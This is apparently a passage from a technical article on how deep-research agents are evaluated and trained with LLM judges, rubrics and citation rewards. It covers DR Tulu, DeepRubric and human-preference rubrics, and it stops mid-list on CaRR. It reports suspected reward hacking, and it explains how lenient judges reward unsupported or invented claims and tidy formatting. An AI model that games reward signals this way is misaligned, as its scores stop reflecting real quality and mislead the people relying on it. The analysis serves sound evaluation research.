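Experts agree much more when they answer narrower questions. For DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues took 12 reports from different fields and had annotators decide whether each report covered each criterion in its rubric, which gave 3,695 judgments to make. Two annotators labelled each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels, and a third settled disagreements. The kappa between the first two was 0.841, which means they gave the same label more than 84% of the time.

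Huang and colleagues then scored three judges against the final labels using macro-F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Judge | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 |

In the second column, "partly satisfied" counts as not satisfied. All three judges match the experts better under this rule, and DeepSeek improves most. Much of the disagreement was therefore about partial coverage, so Huang and colleagues use two labels for the benchmark's scores.

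The annotators worked without seeing the judge's verdicts, which matters because a verdict can sway the people who see it. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read the judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria and marked each as reasonable or unreasonable. They called 97.5% of them reasonable. But someone who finds a 7 out of 10 reasonable might have given a 5 without seeing the judge's score. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 passages on which the experts had disagreed with the judge about relevance, along with the judge's reasons where available. The experts kept their own answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. In the rest, they switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a matter of opinion.

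### Why experts agree on criteria but not on preferences

The results so far, with the Allen Institute's follow-up study of citations in the last row, are:

| Source | Question | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Which report is better, or is it a tie? | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Du and colleagues | Which report scores higher? | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Which report is better? | 58% | 68% |
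| Huang and colleagues | Does the report cover this point? | kappa 0.84 | macro-F1 0.89 |
| Hwang and colleagues, follow-up | Do the sources fully support this claim? | – | 69% |

The rows use different statistics, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. The gap between coverage and preference is too large to be explained by the difference in statistics.

An annotator can check whether a report names a publisher by finding the passage, but an expert choosing the better of two reports has to weigh a missing publisher against, for example, a clearer comparison of protocols. Experts weigh these things differently, so they may disagree even when they read the reports equally carefully. When Hwang and colleagues compared the experts' preferences with their own ratings of the same reports, one expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another cared more about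 whether citations supported the claims.

This also explains why an overall preference is a bad test of a score for a single criterion. On a set of 20 questions, the judge's coverage score agreed with experts' overall preferences on only 25% of pairs. When the experts rated coverage directly, agreement on the same questions rose to 58%. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from comparing the coverage score with preferences that depended on things other than coverage.

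Time may also matter, because an expert who has 45 to 50 minutes for three reports has about 16 minutes for each, enough to read it but not to check dozens of citations. Preferences collected this way are weak evidence of whether the citations support the reports' claims.

High agreement on whether reports meet the criteria doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. Two annotators can agree that a report omits a fact that doesn't matter to readers. Huang and colleagues therefore also had three experts rate 72 whole reports for breadth, depth and overall quality, and compared the average ratings with the benchmark's scores. Within each task, the tau was between 0.70 and 0.75. For overall quality, the benchmark's combination of breadth and depth had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings, whereas a plain average of the verdicts on the criteria had a correlation of only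 0.60.

Experts can also grade the rubrics. Hwang and colleagues showed experts three rubrics for the same question, just after the experts had ranked reports on that question. The experts preferred the benchmark's automatic rubrics in 70% of their comparisons, rubrics that a model wrote in the style of DeepResearch Bench in 40%, and rubrics written by people in 28%. The experts were told to value comprehensive coverage, which may have favoured long lists, but the result suggests that a rubric isn't better just because a person wrote it.

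### Giving the judge what the experts know

More detailed criteria don't necessarily make a judge agree more with experts. *DEER* compared five judges with two expert ratings for each of 45 reports, adding one part of the method at a time. When asked only for an overall score, the judges agreed with the experts on 68% of pairs on average. Adding broad dimensions of quality raised this to 77%, but splitting these into detailed criteria didn't raise it further (76%). Agreement rose to 84% when the judges also received expert-written guidance for each task, listing what an adequate report had to contain. The experts agreed with each other on 79% of pairs.

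The guidance supplies the knowledge that a general rubric leaves to the judge, but it costs expert time for every new task.

The Allen Institute study suggests that judges also match experts' preferences less well when the experts are true specialists in the topic. The judge matched 65.0% of experts' preferences when they chose questions near their field, but 57.3% when they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. These figures come from 60 and 75 pairs, so the drop could be chance. The 151 disputed passages are better evidence, since experts in their own speciality were significantly less willing to switch to the judge's answer.

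From all this, Hwang and colleagues recommend the following:

- Use overall preferences only to test a ranking of systems. To test a single measure, have experts rate that measure under the same instructions as the judge.
- Report who the experts were, which systems they compared and where they disagreed with the judge.
- Choose experts to suit the purpose. Specialists who write their own questions are best for checking details, while people with general knowledge of the field may better represent ordinary users.

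Developers also need to repeat the test for their own task, since a judge that works in one field may fail in another. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a small test on investment reports, GPT-5 agreed with experts on 75% to 85% of comparisons, depending on which agent's reports it judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 45%, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 30% to 45%. On RACE's tasks, by contrast, four judges were within about three points of one another.

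### A preference for machine writing

A judge can also have a bias that comparing only AI systems won't reveal. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews by people and by AI systems. Its judge, a Qwen model, agreed moderately with experts on whether a draft covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55), but agreed less on whether the claims were supported and on structure.

For overall usefulness, the experts ranked the human drafts first, but the judge gave them an Elo score of 310, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Taken literally, a lead of 2,180 means that the judge would prefer the human draft about once in 280,000 comparisons. The researchers suspect that it mistakes fluent, model-like writing for quality. If a company used such a judge to decide whether an agent could replace its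 analysts, the result would favor the agent almost regardless of how good the analysts' work was.

### What a lenient judge does to a citation score

In the Allen Institute's first test of citations, the experts chose which claims to check and often picked different ones from the judge. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also checked, using the same kind of source excerpts. They were told to call a claim fully supported only if the sources covered every part of it.

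The researchers agreed with the judge on 69% of the claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim as fully supported and the researchers hadn't. They agreed with the judge 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported its claim.

These numbers give a rough estimate of how much the judge inflates citation recall. It disagreed with the researchers on 31% of claims. It was too lenient on 85% of those, or about 26% of all claims, and too strict on the other 5%. The net effect is

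$$0.31 \times (0.85 - 0.15) \approx 0.22.$$

If the judge reported a citation recall of 80% on these claims, the researchers would put it at about 58%. With only 80 claims, the true difference could plausibly be 10 to 33 points. The researchers may also have been too strict in some cases.

Subtracting 22 points from every score would be a mistake, because a lenient judge helps weak agents more than strong ones. Let $p$ be the true share of supported claims, $s$ the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The reported score is then

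$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose the researchers had accepted 40 of the 80 claims. The judge would have rejected about 4 of these and accepted about 21 of the other 40, so $s$ would be 0.90 and $f$ about 0.53. An agent with support for 90% of its claims would score 86%, and one with support for only 50% would score 71%. The judge's errors would shrink the gap between the two agents from 40 points to 15.

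A developer who has measured $s$ and $f$ can correct for this:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

DeepResearch Bench compared the judge in FACT, its citation check, with people on 100 claim-source pairs. The judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" labels and 92% of the "not support" labels, so $s$ is 0.96 and $f$ is 0.08. Correcting for the judge's errors with these values raises the citation accuracy of OpenAI's agent from 78.0% to 79.5%, so leniency is hardly a problem here.

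Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, so the difference probably comes from the task. FACT's judge checks whether one page contains enough evidence for a statement, while the researchers in the other study required support for every part of a claim. The FACT test also has only 100 pairs. If about a fifth of them were unsupported, as in the benchmark's results, the 92% is based on only about 20 pairs.

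The correction also assumes that $f$ is the same for every agent. The judge will miss more errors from an agent whose claims are mostly right but include one unsupported detail than from an agent that cites irrelevant pages. To compare two agents fairly, a developer should check a sample of claims from each. Leniency is a bigger danger in training because the policy adapts to the judge.

### What human testers noticed at Anthropic

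*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude's research mode, in which a lead agent directs several others. A single model call graded each result on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality, and whether the agent used the right tools a reasonable number of times. It returned scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail. Anthropic had also tried using several judges to grade the separate parts, but found that the single call was the most consistent and closest to human judgement, though the article gives no agreement figures. The judge worked especially well when a question had a clear answer, such as which drug companies have the three largest research budgets.

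Anthropic started with about 20 questions based on real use. That was enough at first, since a single change to the instructions could raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. With 20 questions, though, a rise from 70% to 75% is one more success, which could be luck.

Human testers noticed that the early agents consistently chose content farms, which publish pages designed to rank well in search engines, over better but lower-ranked sources such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. A report built on such pages can still pass a citation check. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped. It is unclear from the account whether the judge was already scoring source quality when the testers noticed the problem.

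A source quality criterion might not have caught it anyway. *DEER* counts personal blogs as unreliable, so an agent that followed the testers' advice and cited a specialist's blog could lose points for it.

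## Training an agent on rubric scores

To train an agent on rubric scores, a developer has it write several reports on the same question, scores them with a judge, and adjusts the agent to write more like the high-scoring ones.

### What OpenAI and Alibaba disclose

OpenAI describes its agent's training in three short paragraphs of the system card. The company made new browsing datasets for research tasks and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning. A reasoning model graded each response against a known answer or, for open-ended tasks, a rubric. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Fulford said the team fine-tuned o3 on hard browsing tasks it had collected, along with other reasoning tasks. Tobin said that "you get what you optimize for" is probably the number one lesson of machine learning.

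The card omits the share of tasks that had rubrics, who wrote the criteria, and whether the grader opened the cited pages. If only a tenth of the tasks had rubrics, the agent would have learned mostly to find facts, and rubric scores would have had little effect on its reports.

Alibaba released the weights of its agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, but not the training data or training code, according to a comparison in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba trained the agent mainly on questions with short answers, which a program can check without a rubric.

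DR Tulu is an agent built mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers released the model, data, rubrics and training code, which makes it much easier to see how this kind of training works.

### Learning from 16,000 examples

DR Tulu starts from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model. Reinforcement learning works badly on a model that can't yet do the task, because the judge can only choose among poor reports. Shao and colleagues therefore first trained the model to imitate a stronger one.

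GPT-5 produced most of the examples by working through questions with the same search tools, while the researchers recorded its reasoning, searches and final answers. They discarded examples in the wrong format and, for questions with a known answer, those with a wrong answer. About 16,000 examples remained, roughly 10,300 of them long-form. Many of the long-form questions came from real users, and a model had filtered them to keep those that needed several searches and some synthesis. Only a fifth of the questions from one source and a tenth from the other passed this filter.

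### Rubrics that grow during training

The reinforcement learning stage used about 9,000 different questions, all calling for long answers. About 4,000 came with rubrics from an earlier dataset. For each of the others, a model wrote criteria based on the top ten search results for the question. These initial criteria stayed in place throughout training.

Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight reports on each of 32 questions, searching as it goes.
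2. GPT-4.1 reads the eight reports on a question, with their searches and the existing criteria, and proposes up to five new criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores every report on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the software combines the scores with the weighted formula used for benchmarks. It adds smaller rewards for format, searching and citations.
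4. The training algorithm updates the policy.
5. The software drops any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. It keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most.

GPT-4.1, which writes the new criteria, can compare eight answers and the results of eight separate searches, which the policy couldn't do while writing. Suppose one of eight reports on heat pumps mentions a local rebate that the other seven missed. GPT-4.1 can add a criterion about the rebate, and the policy will learn to look for such things. This partly solves the problem that a rubric can't include what its author didn't know.

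New criteria can also penalise faults that nobody foresaw. In a small trial, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its responses were Python code. A fixed rubric did not cover this, but the growing rubric soon included criteria against irrelevant code, and the code became rarer.

Searching also makes the criteria more specific. Only 22% of the criteria a model wrote from the question alone stated what a report should say, rather than which topics to discuss. The share was 56% for the initial search-based criteria and 52% for those added during training. A model with web access checked the facts in these specific criteria and gave them average accuracy scores of 94%, 97% and 100%.

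### One update, with four reports

DR Tulu uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the reports in a group with one another. If $R_1, \dots, R_G$ are the rewards of the $G$ reports on a question, report $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

This number replaces $R(\tau)$ in the basic update formula. A positive advantage makes everything the policy wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The update excludes text returned by the search tools, since the policy didn't write it.

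Suppose the policy writes four reports about the Fediverse, and the judge applies the four criteria from the earlier example, with their weights in brackets:

| Report | Compares protocols (3) | Publisher and result (2) | Cost of moderation (1) | False claim about servers (−2) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | −1.4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
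| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The mean score is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so report A's advantage is (0.33 − 0.50) / 0.12, or about −1.4. The update makes report C more likely and report A less likely, including A's good comparison of the protocols. Report D contains the same false claim as A, but it also gives the publisher's result, so its score equals the mean and it has no effect on the update.

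Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the size of the differences doesn't matter. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.51 would give the same advantages of −1.4, 0, 1.4 and 0. When the reports in a group are almost equally good, a small random error by the judge can therefore have as much influence as a real difference in quality.

### What happens to a requirement that every report misses

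Two of the four criteria in this example don't affect the update, because every report scores the same on them. All the reports compare the protocols, and none discusses the cost of moderation. Dropping both criteria changes the scores to −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0 but leaves the advantages the same.

Dropping such criteria saves judge calls and makes room for more useful ones. But the cost of moderation may be exactly what the reader needs to know, and GRPO won't train the policy to discuss it, however much weight the criterion has, because GRPO can only reinforce what at least one report in the group already does.

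Chance may eventually produce such a report. If one report in 100 discusses moderation, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing one. DR Tulu's training went through its questions about 14 times, which raises the chance to about 68% for each question. For something that only one report in 1,000 does, it is about 11%. (These figures assume that the policy's habits don't change in the meantime.)

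This only helps if the criterion is still in the rubric when that report appears. Shao and colleagues keep the initial criteria permanently, so one about moderation would still be there. The criteria added during training are less useful here, because the instructions for writing them are to find differences among the actual reports. If all eight reports miss something and the first search missed it too, the rubric will probably never include it.

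A criterion that every report meets can also matter later, because the policy may get worse at meeting it once nothing rewards the behaviour. In a similar case, DR Tulu's citations got worse after the researchers had left the citation reward off for a long stretch.

Keeping the criteria with the most varied scores can also favor vague criteria. For a criterion with a yes-or-no verdict, the standard deviation is highest when four reports pass and four fail. That can happen because four reports are better, or because the criterion is so vague that the judge decides almost at random, and the selection rule treats both cases the same. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave nearly identical average scores when it graded the same answers twice, but this doesn't rule out random verdicts on single criteria, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average.

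### DR Tulu's results

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on four benchmarks that grade long answers with rubrics: ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench, HealthBench and ResearchQA. HealthBench covers medical questions and uses criteria from experts. ResearchQA covers 75 academic fields and takes its questions and criteria from published surveys.

| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
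|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI deep research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

By these averages, imitation added 22.0 points and reinforcement learning 11.7. The second row seems to contain an arithmetic error, though, since its four scores average 54.5. The gain from reinforcement learning would then be 11.1 points, which is still substantial, and all four scores rose, by 6.4 to 16.0 points.

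The comparisons with other agents are less clear. DR Tulu has a slightly higher average than OpenAI's agent, but OpenAI's agent scores higher on three of the four benchmarks. DR Tulu scores higher only on ScholarQA-CS2, which comes from the Allen Institute. Many of DR Tulu's training questions resemble that benchmark's requests about scientific literature. Some of the OpenAI agent's scores also come from samples of only 100 questions.

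DR Tulu's average lead of 15.6 points over Tongyi DeepResearch comes mostly from citations. Half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score depends on them, and Tongyi's agent gives none. Counting only the content half of that benchmark would shrink the lead to about 6 points.

Training took 70 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 27,000 GPU-hours, compared with 136 GPU-hours for imitation. More GPUs wouldn't have helped, because limits on the search services slowed the rollouts. At one point the researchers accidentally ran out of search credits, and the model's benchmark scores kept improving even while it trained with a search tool that returned only errors.

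The policy wrote about a million reports in 4,000 steps. People would need around 270,000 hours to grade that many at the Allen Institute experts' pace of about 16 minutes per report.

### Do better rubrics train better agents?

To test how much the rubric matters, Shao and colleagues trained the same early version of the model for 500 steps with each of three kinds of fixed rubric. The first was a general rubric that was the same for every question and asked for qualities such as comprehensiveness and coherence. A model wrote the other two kinds for each question. It wrote closed-book rubrics from the question alone and search-based rubrics after reading search results.

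| Rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Search-based rubrics have the best average, but almost all of the improvement is on ScholarQA-CS2. With the general and closed-book rubrics, scores on the other three benchmarks all fell. With search-based rubrics, one rose slightly, one barely changed and one fell by 1.7 points. These runs used only questions about scientific literature, so the model may have become better at one kind of report and slightly worse at others. The experiment is decent evidence that specific rubrics harm performance less outside the training topic, but weaker evidence that they improve reports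 in general.

Adding new criteria during training raised the average by up to 2 points over search-based rubrics alone, and the gap widened over time. Both versions also beat a run with random rewards, which is a useful control because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve on some tests even when the reward is meaningless. The researchers presumably ran each version only once because of the cost, so a difference of 2 points could be partly luck.

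### Training with a weak judge

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini are stronger models than Qwen3-8B, so DR Tulu may have improved by acquiring knowledge from the GPT models. Shao and colleagues tested this by using Qwen3-8B to write the new criteria and grade the reports. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. They conclude that the method doesn't depend on a stronger model.

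A weak model could plausibly do this job, because checking whether a report mentions a rebate is easier than finding the rebate. But most of the improvement was again on ScholarQA-CS2, where the score rose by 13.0 points, while the other three scores rose by 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1 points. The GPT models had also made only modest gains on those three benchmarks by that stage (4.1, 1.7 and 1.1 points), and DR Tulu made most of its progress on them over the next 3,000 steps. Nobody has shown that the weak judge would have produced similar gains over those steps.

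### Learning to write rubrics from human preferences

Models write DR Tulu's rubrics, and no step in the process checks whether the rubrics match what people care about. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write criteria that agree with human choices.

The researchers collected 5,651 pairs of reports, each pair on the same question. For each pair, three raters from a group of sixteen, all with at least a master's degree, chose the better report. The researchers had filtered out weak reports, so the choices were often close. The raters agreed with one another 71.4% of the time.

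GRPO also trains the rubric writer, which sees only the question and produces one rubric per rollout. A judge uses the rubric to score both reports, and the rubric writer receives a reward of +1 if the report that most raters preferred gets the higher score and −1 otherwise. The reward also includes a model's rating of how coherent and complete the rubric is, and a penalty if the rubric is in the wrong format.

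Lv and colleagues tested several ways of choosing between reports on pairs they had held back from training:

| How the judge chose the better report | Agreement with the raters' majority |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5, directly and without a rubric | 59.9% |
| Rubrics from GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-30B trained on human preferences alone | 64.8% |
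| Qwen3-30B trained on the full reward | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than random guessing. The best rubric writer beat GPT-5 by about 5 percentage points, or 28 of the roughly 570 test pairs. Most of that gain came from the human preferences, and the small extra gain from the full reward could easily be due to chance.

Lv and colleagues treat the raters' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound and conclude that their model is close to it. But a judge can agree with the majority more often than raters agree with one another. If every pair were equally hard and the raters made independent mistakes, the upper bound would be about 92%, so there may be much more room for improvement than the paper suggests.

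The researchers then used the rubrics to train Tongyi DeepResearch in their own workflow, where the model plays several roles. Before this training, it scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench. Training with GPT-5's rubrics raised the score to 43.4, and training with the learned rubrics raised it to 49.3. In a simpler, single-agent workflow, training with the learned rubrics raised the score from 40.5 to 45.2.

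Surprisingly, rubrics that were 5 points more accurate produced a gain more than four times as large. Small improvements in the reward may add up over many updates. The learned rubrics may also give credit for qualities that the benchmark's judge happens to score highly. A benchmark score can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for readers.

The agent trained on 32 GPUs, and the large Qwen model that did the grading ran on another 192. The rubric writer gets only the question, so its rubrics can't require facts it lacks.

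### DeepRubric: writing the question last

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by collecting the evidence before writing the question and its rubric. This avoids having to guess what a short question requires.

A model starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and splits it into sub-questions, which it splits again, up to three levels deep. It keeps a sub-question only if it finds documents that help answer it. For heat pumps, one branch might lead from costs to subsidies and then to a particular rebate. The resulting tree has about 55 sub-questions on average.

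The model then works back from the ends of the branches to write a research question that covers the most important ones, along with a rubric. A rubric has seven criteria on average. About 58% of them require specific facts, each with supporting documents, and the rest concern comparison or reasoning. GPT-5.1 checks that the question, evidence and criteria fit together. It revised 91.5% of the 9,838 examples and rejected 7.9%, leaving 9,064.

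Zhu and colleagues also began with Qwen3-8B, but trained it to imitate only 200 examples. They then trained it with GRPO for 140 steps using fixed rubrics. The rubric score made up half of the reward, and format, citations and searching made up the rest. During training, the agent searched a local copy of the documents, which avoided delays from web services.

Zhu and colleagues raised their agent's average score on three of DR Tulu's four benchmarks (all except HealthBench) from 60.8 after imitation to 68.3, using 750 GPU-hours. DR Tulu had reached 68.2 after 1,900 steps and 9,700 GPU-hours. Zhu and colleagues estimate their total cost at $1,700, compared with at least $30,000 for DR Tulu.

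The comparison is with an intermediate version of DR Tulu. The final version averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks, but took 27,000 GPU-hours. The number of reports is a better measure than GPU-hours, which also depend on the type of GPU and how long the agent waits for search results. DeepRubric needed about a seventh as many reports (71,680 against 486,400). Training DeepRubric for longer on the same examples didn't help, but doubling both the examples and the steps raised its average to 69.4.

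### Conflicting results on search-based rubrics

Zhu and colleagues also trained agents on the same questions with other rubrics, stopping after 75 steps. The table compares their results with those of the earlier DR Tulu experiment, recalculated for the same three benchmarks.

| Rubric | Shao and colleagues, 500 steps | Zhu and colleagues, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.5 | 60.8 |
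| General | 61.0 | not tested |
| Closed-book | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| Search-based | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| Evidence tree | not tested | 67.1 |

The evidence tree did best by more than 2 points, and even without GPT-5.1's revisions it scored 65.6, still ahead of the other methods. But the two experiments had opposite results on whether searching before writing a rubric helps. Search-based rubrics did 0.5 points better than closed-book ones in the first experiment and 1.5 points worse in the second. Neither gap is large, and the questions, searches and training lengths all differed. These results give a developer with a limited budget little reason to assume that adding a search step will improve the rewards.

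Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics without training an agent. They copied 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each copy, such as names or dates, with plausible false ones. The original scored higher than its altered copy in 93.9% of cases with the tree-based rubrics and 86.8% with the search-based rubrics.

That result is impressive, since each rubric has only about four factual criteria. The judge may have noticed some of the errors while checking something else. A report with one false fact would be a harder and probably more realistic test.

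DeepRubric's questions are also unrealistic because every one has an answer in the document collection, whereas users sometimes ask questions that no available page answers. An agent trained on DeepRubric's questions never has to recognize that evidence is missing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their questions reflect the collection and may not cover what users want.

### Do higher scores mean better reports?

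All three projects trained an agent on a language model's scores and then evaluated it mainly with scores from language models. An agent could do well on both by learning what earns high scores from such models. The training reward isn't a reliable measure of quality. When Shao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the agent earned a higher training reward than the normal version but did much worse on the benchmarks. They suspect reward hacking was part of the reason.

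The benchmarks are at least somewhat independent of the training. ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench use Gemini models as judges, while GPT-4.1-mini graded the training reports and also grades ResearchQA. DR Tulu's gain on ResearchQA is one of the smaller ones, which suggests that learning what GPT-4.1-mini scores highly doesn't explain most of the improvement. The 14.7-point gain on HealthBench is also encouraging, because that benchmark's criteria come from experts.

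Questions with stored answers can test the agent without rubrics. On three sets of short questions, DR Tulu's average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, even though reinforcement learning had used only long-form questions. Most of the gain came from one set, where accuracy rose by 7.1 points. The agent seems to have become better at finding information, which should help its reports, but these tests don't measure how well it combines and explains what it finds.

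Shao and colleagues tested systems on 47 clinical genetics questions, taken from a set of gene variants that medical experts had already assessed. Systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini did better than DR Tulu at including the experts' conclusions in their reports, although DR Tulu's average on the four main benchmarks is about the same as GPT-5's and well above Gemini's. DR Tulu remained competitive on how well it supported its claims, but a clinician would presumably care more about whether the conclusions were right.

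None of the three papers includes in its main results a blind comparison in which people read reports from before and after reinforcement learning and choose the better one. This test would cost much less than the training. If people preferred the later report 60% of the time, 200 comparisons would distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence. At 16 minutes per report, the 200 pairs would take experts about 107 hours.

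## Rewarding accurate citations during training

An agent can earn a high rubric score with bad citations. If a criterion requires the Fediverse report to name a publisher and give its result, the judge gives full marks when both appear, whatever page the report cites for them. Zhu and colleagues show their judge the documents behind each factual criterion, so it can detect a wrong figure, but it still doesn't check whether the report's own link leads to the right page. Most of the report's claims also fall outside the criteria, as with benchmark rubrics.

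Developers therefore add a citation check to the reward. It resembles the checks in benchmarks, but it must be fast and use little compute because it runs on every report the policy writes.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

In DR Tulu's reports, each cited claim includes the ID of a snippet, a passage that one of the agent's searches returned. The training software keeps these snippets, so the judge can check a citation without opening a web page. A simple program can detect IDs that the agent made up, because they match no snippet.

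Shao and colleagues split the report into claims and give each claim $c$ two scores. The recall score $r(c)$ is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and $r(c)$ is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The precision score $p(c)$ is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. Uncited claims get a precision of 1. The two scores combine into

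$$F_1(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c) + p(c)},$$

or 0 if both are 0. With $\bar{F}_1$ as the average over all claims, the citation reward is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F}_1 + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}},$$

where $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of cited IDs that match a snippet.

The precision score makes very little difference to $F_1$. Snippets that support a claim, even partly, are almost certainly relevant to it, and if they don't support it, $F_1$ is 0 whatever the precision. In practice, each claim scores 1, 0.67 or 0, depending on its recall score.

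### DeepRubric's version, worked for one report

Zhu and colleagues adapted this reward for DeepRubric. They kept the 0.6 and 0.4 but made the format score more elaborate:

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = v\,m\,(0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n).$$

Here $v$ is the share of cited IDs that match a snippet, and $m$ is the share of cited passages that aren't trivially short. The spread $d$ is high when citations are distributed evenly through the report, and $n$ is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

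The report in the earlier example has 40 claims that need a source. Suppose it also has 10 sentences that need none, such as transitions, and that three of the six cited claims without full support have partial support.

| Kind of claim | Number | $F_1$ of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, fully supported | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Cited, partly supported | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Cited, not supported | 3 | 0 | 0 |
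| Uncited, needs a source | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs no source | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The average is 36/50, or 0.72. Suppose also that 18 of the report's 20 IDs match a snippet ($v = 0.9$), that none of the cited passages is too short ($m = 1$), and that $d$ is 0.8 and $n$ is 1. Then

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = 0.9 \times (0.7 + 0.08 + 0.2) \approx 0.88,$$
$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \times 0.72 + 0.4 \times 0.88 \approx 0.78.$$

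If none of the 30 cited claims had any support, the reward would still be about 0.47, mostly for tidy formatting.

The judge's instructions are lenient too. A claim counts as partly supported if more than half of it is supported, even when a small part contradicts the snippet. A sentence with the right newspaper and month but an invented follower count could therefore earn 0.67.

### Weight and cost

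DeepRubric's total reward weights the rubric score at 0.5, citations and format at 0.2 each, and searching at 0.1. Fixing one unsupported claim in the 50-claim report raises the total by $0.2 \times 0.6 / 50$, or 0.0024. Fully meeting one more of seven equally weighted criteria raises it by $0.5 / 7$, or about 0.071, about as much as fixing 30 claims. The policy therefore gains far more by covering another topic than by fixing citations on topics it already covers.

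How much each part of the reward influences training depends on more than its nominal weight. If eight reports meet the same criteria but differ in their citations, the citations determine which reports GRPO reinforces.

Checking citations also takes up most of the judge's time. The judge gives two verdicts on each cited claim and one on each uncited claim, so the 50-claim report needs 80 citation verdicts, compared with seven for the rubric. At that rate, the 71,680 reports in DeepRubric's training would need about 5.7 million citation verdicts, though the real number may be much lower because a small model's reports are probably shorter. Zhu and colleagues kept this affordable by using an open-weights judge.

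### CaRR: a chain of evidence for a short answer

Another way to reward citations is to decide in advance which facts the agent has to support. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions whose short answers take several steps to find. Training on such questions usually rewards only the right answer, so an agent can earn the reward by guessing or by using only the last few clues.

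Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), starts with a language model that splits the question into single-step facts about unnamed things, called hidden entities. Suppose the question is: "At which university, in a port city, did the founder of the newspaper that joined the Fediverse in March 2024 study?" The model might produce four facts:

1. Newspaper N joined the Fediverse in March 2024.
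2. Person P founded N.
3. P studied at university U.
4. U is in a port city.

After each rollout, a judge and a program check the final response:

1. The judge looks for the name of each hidden entity. A fact stays in play only if the response names everything in it.
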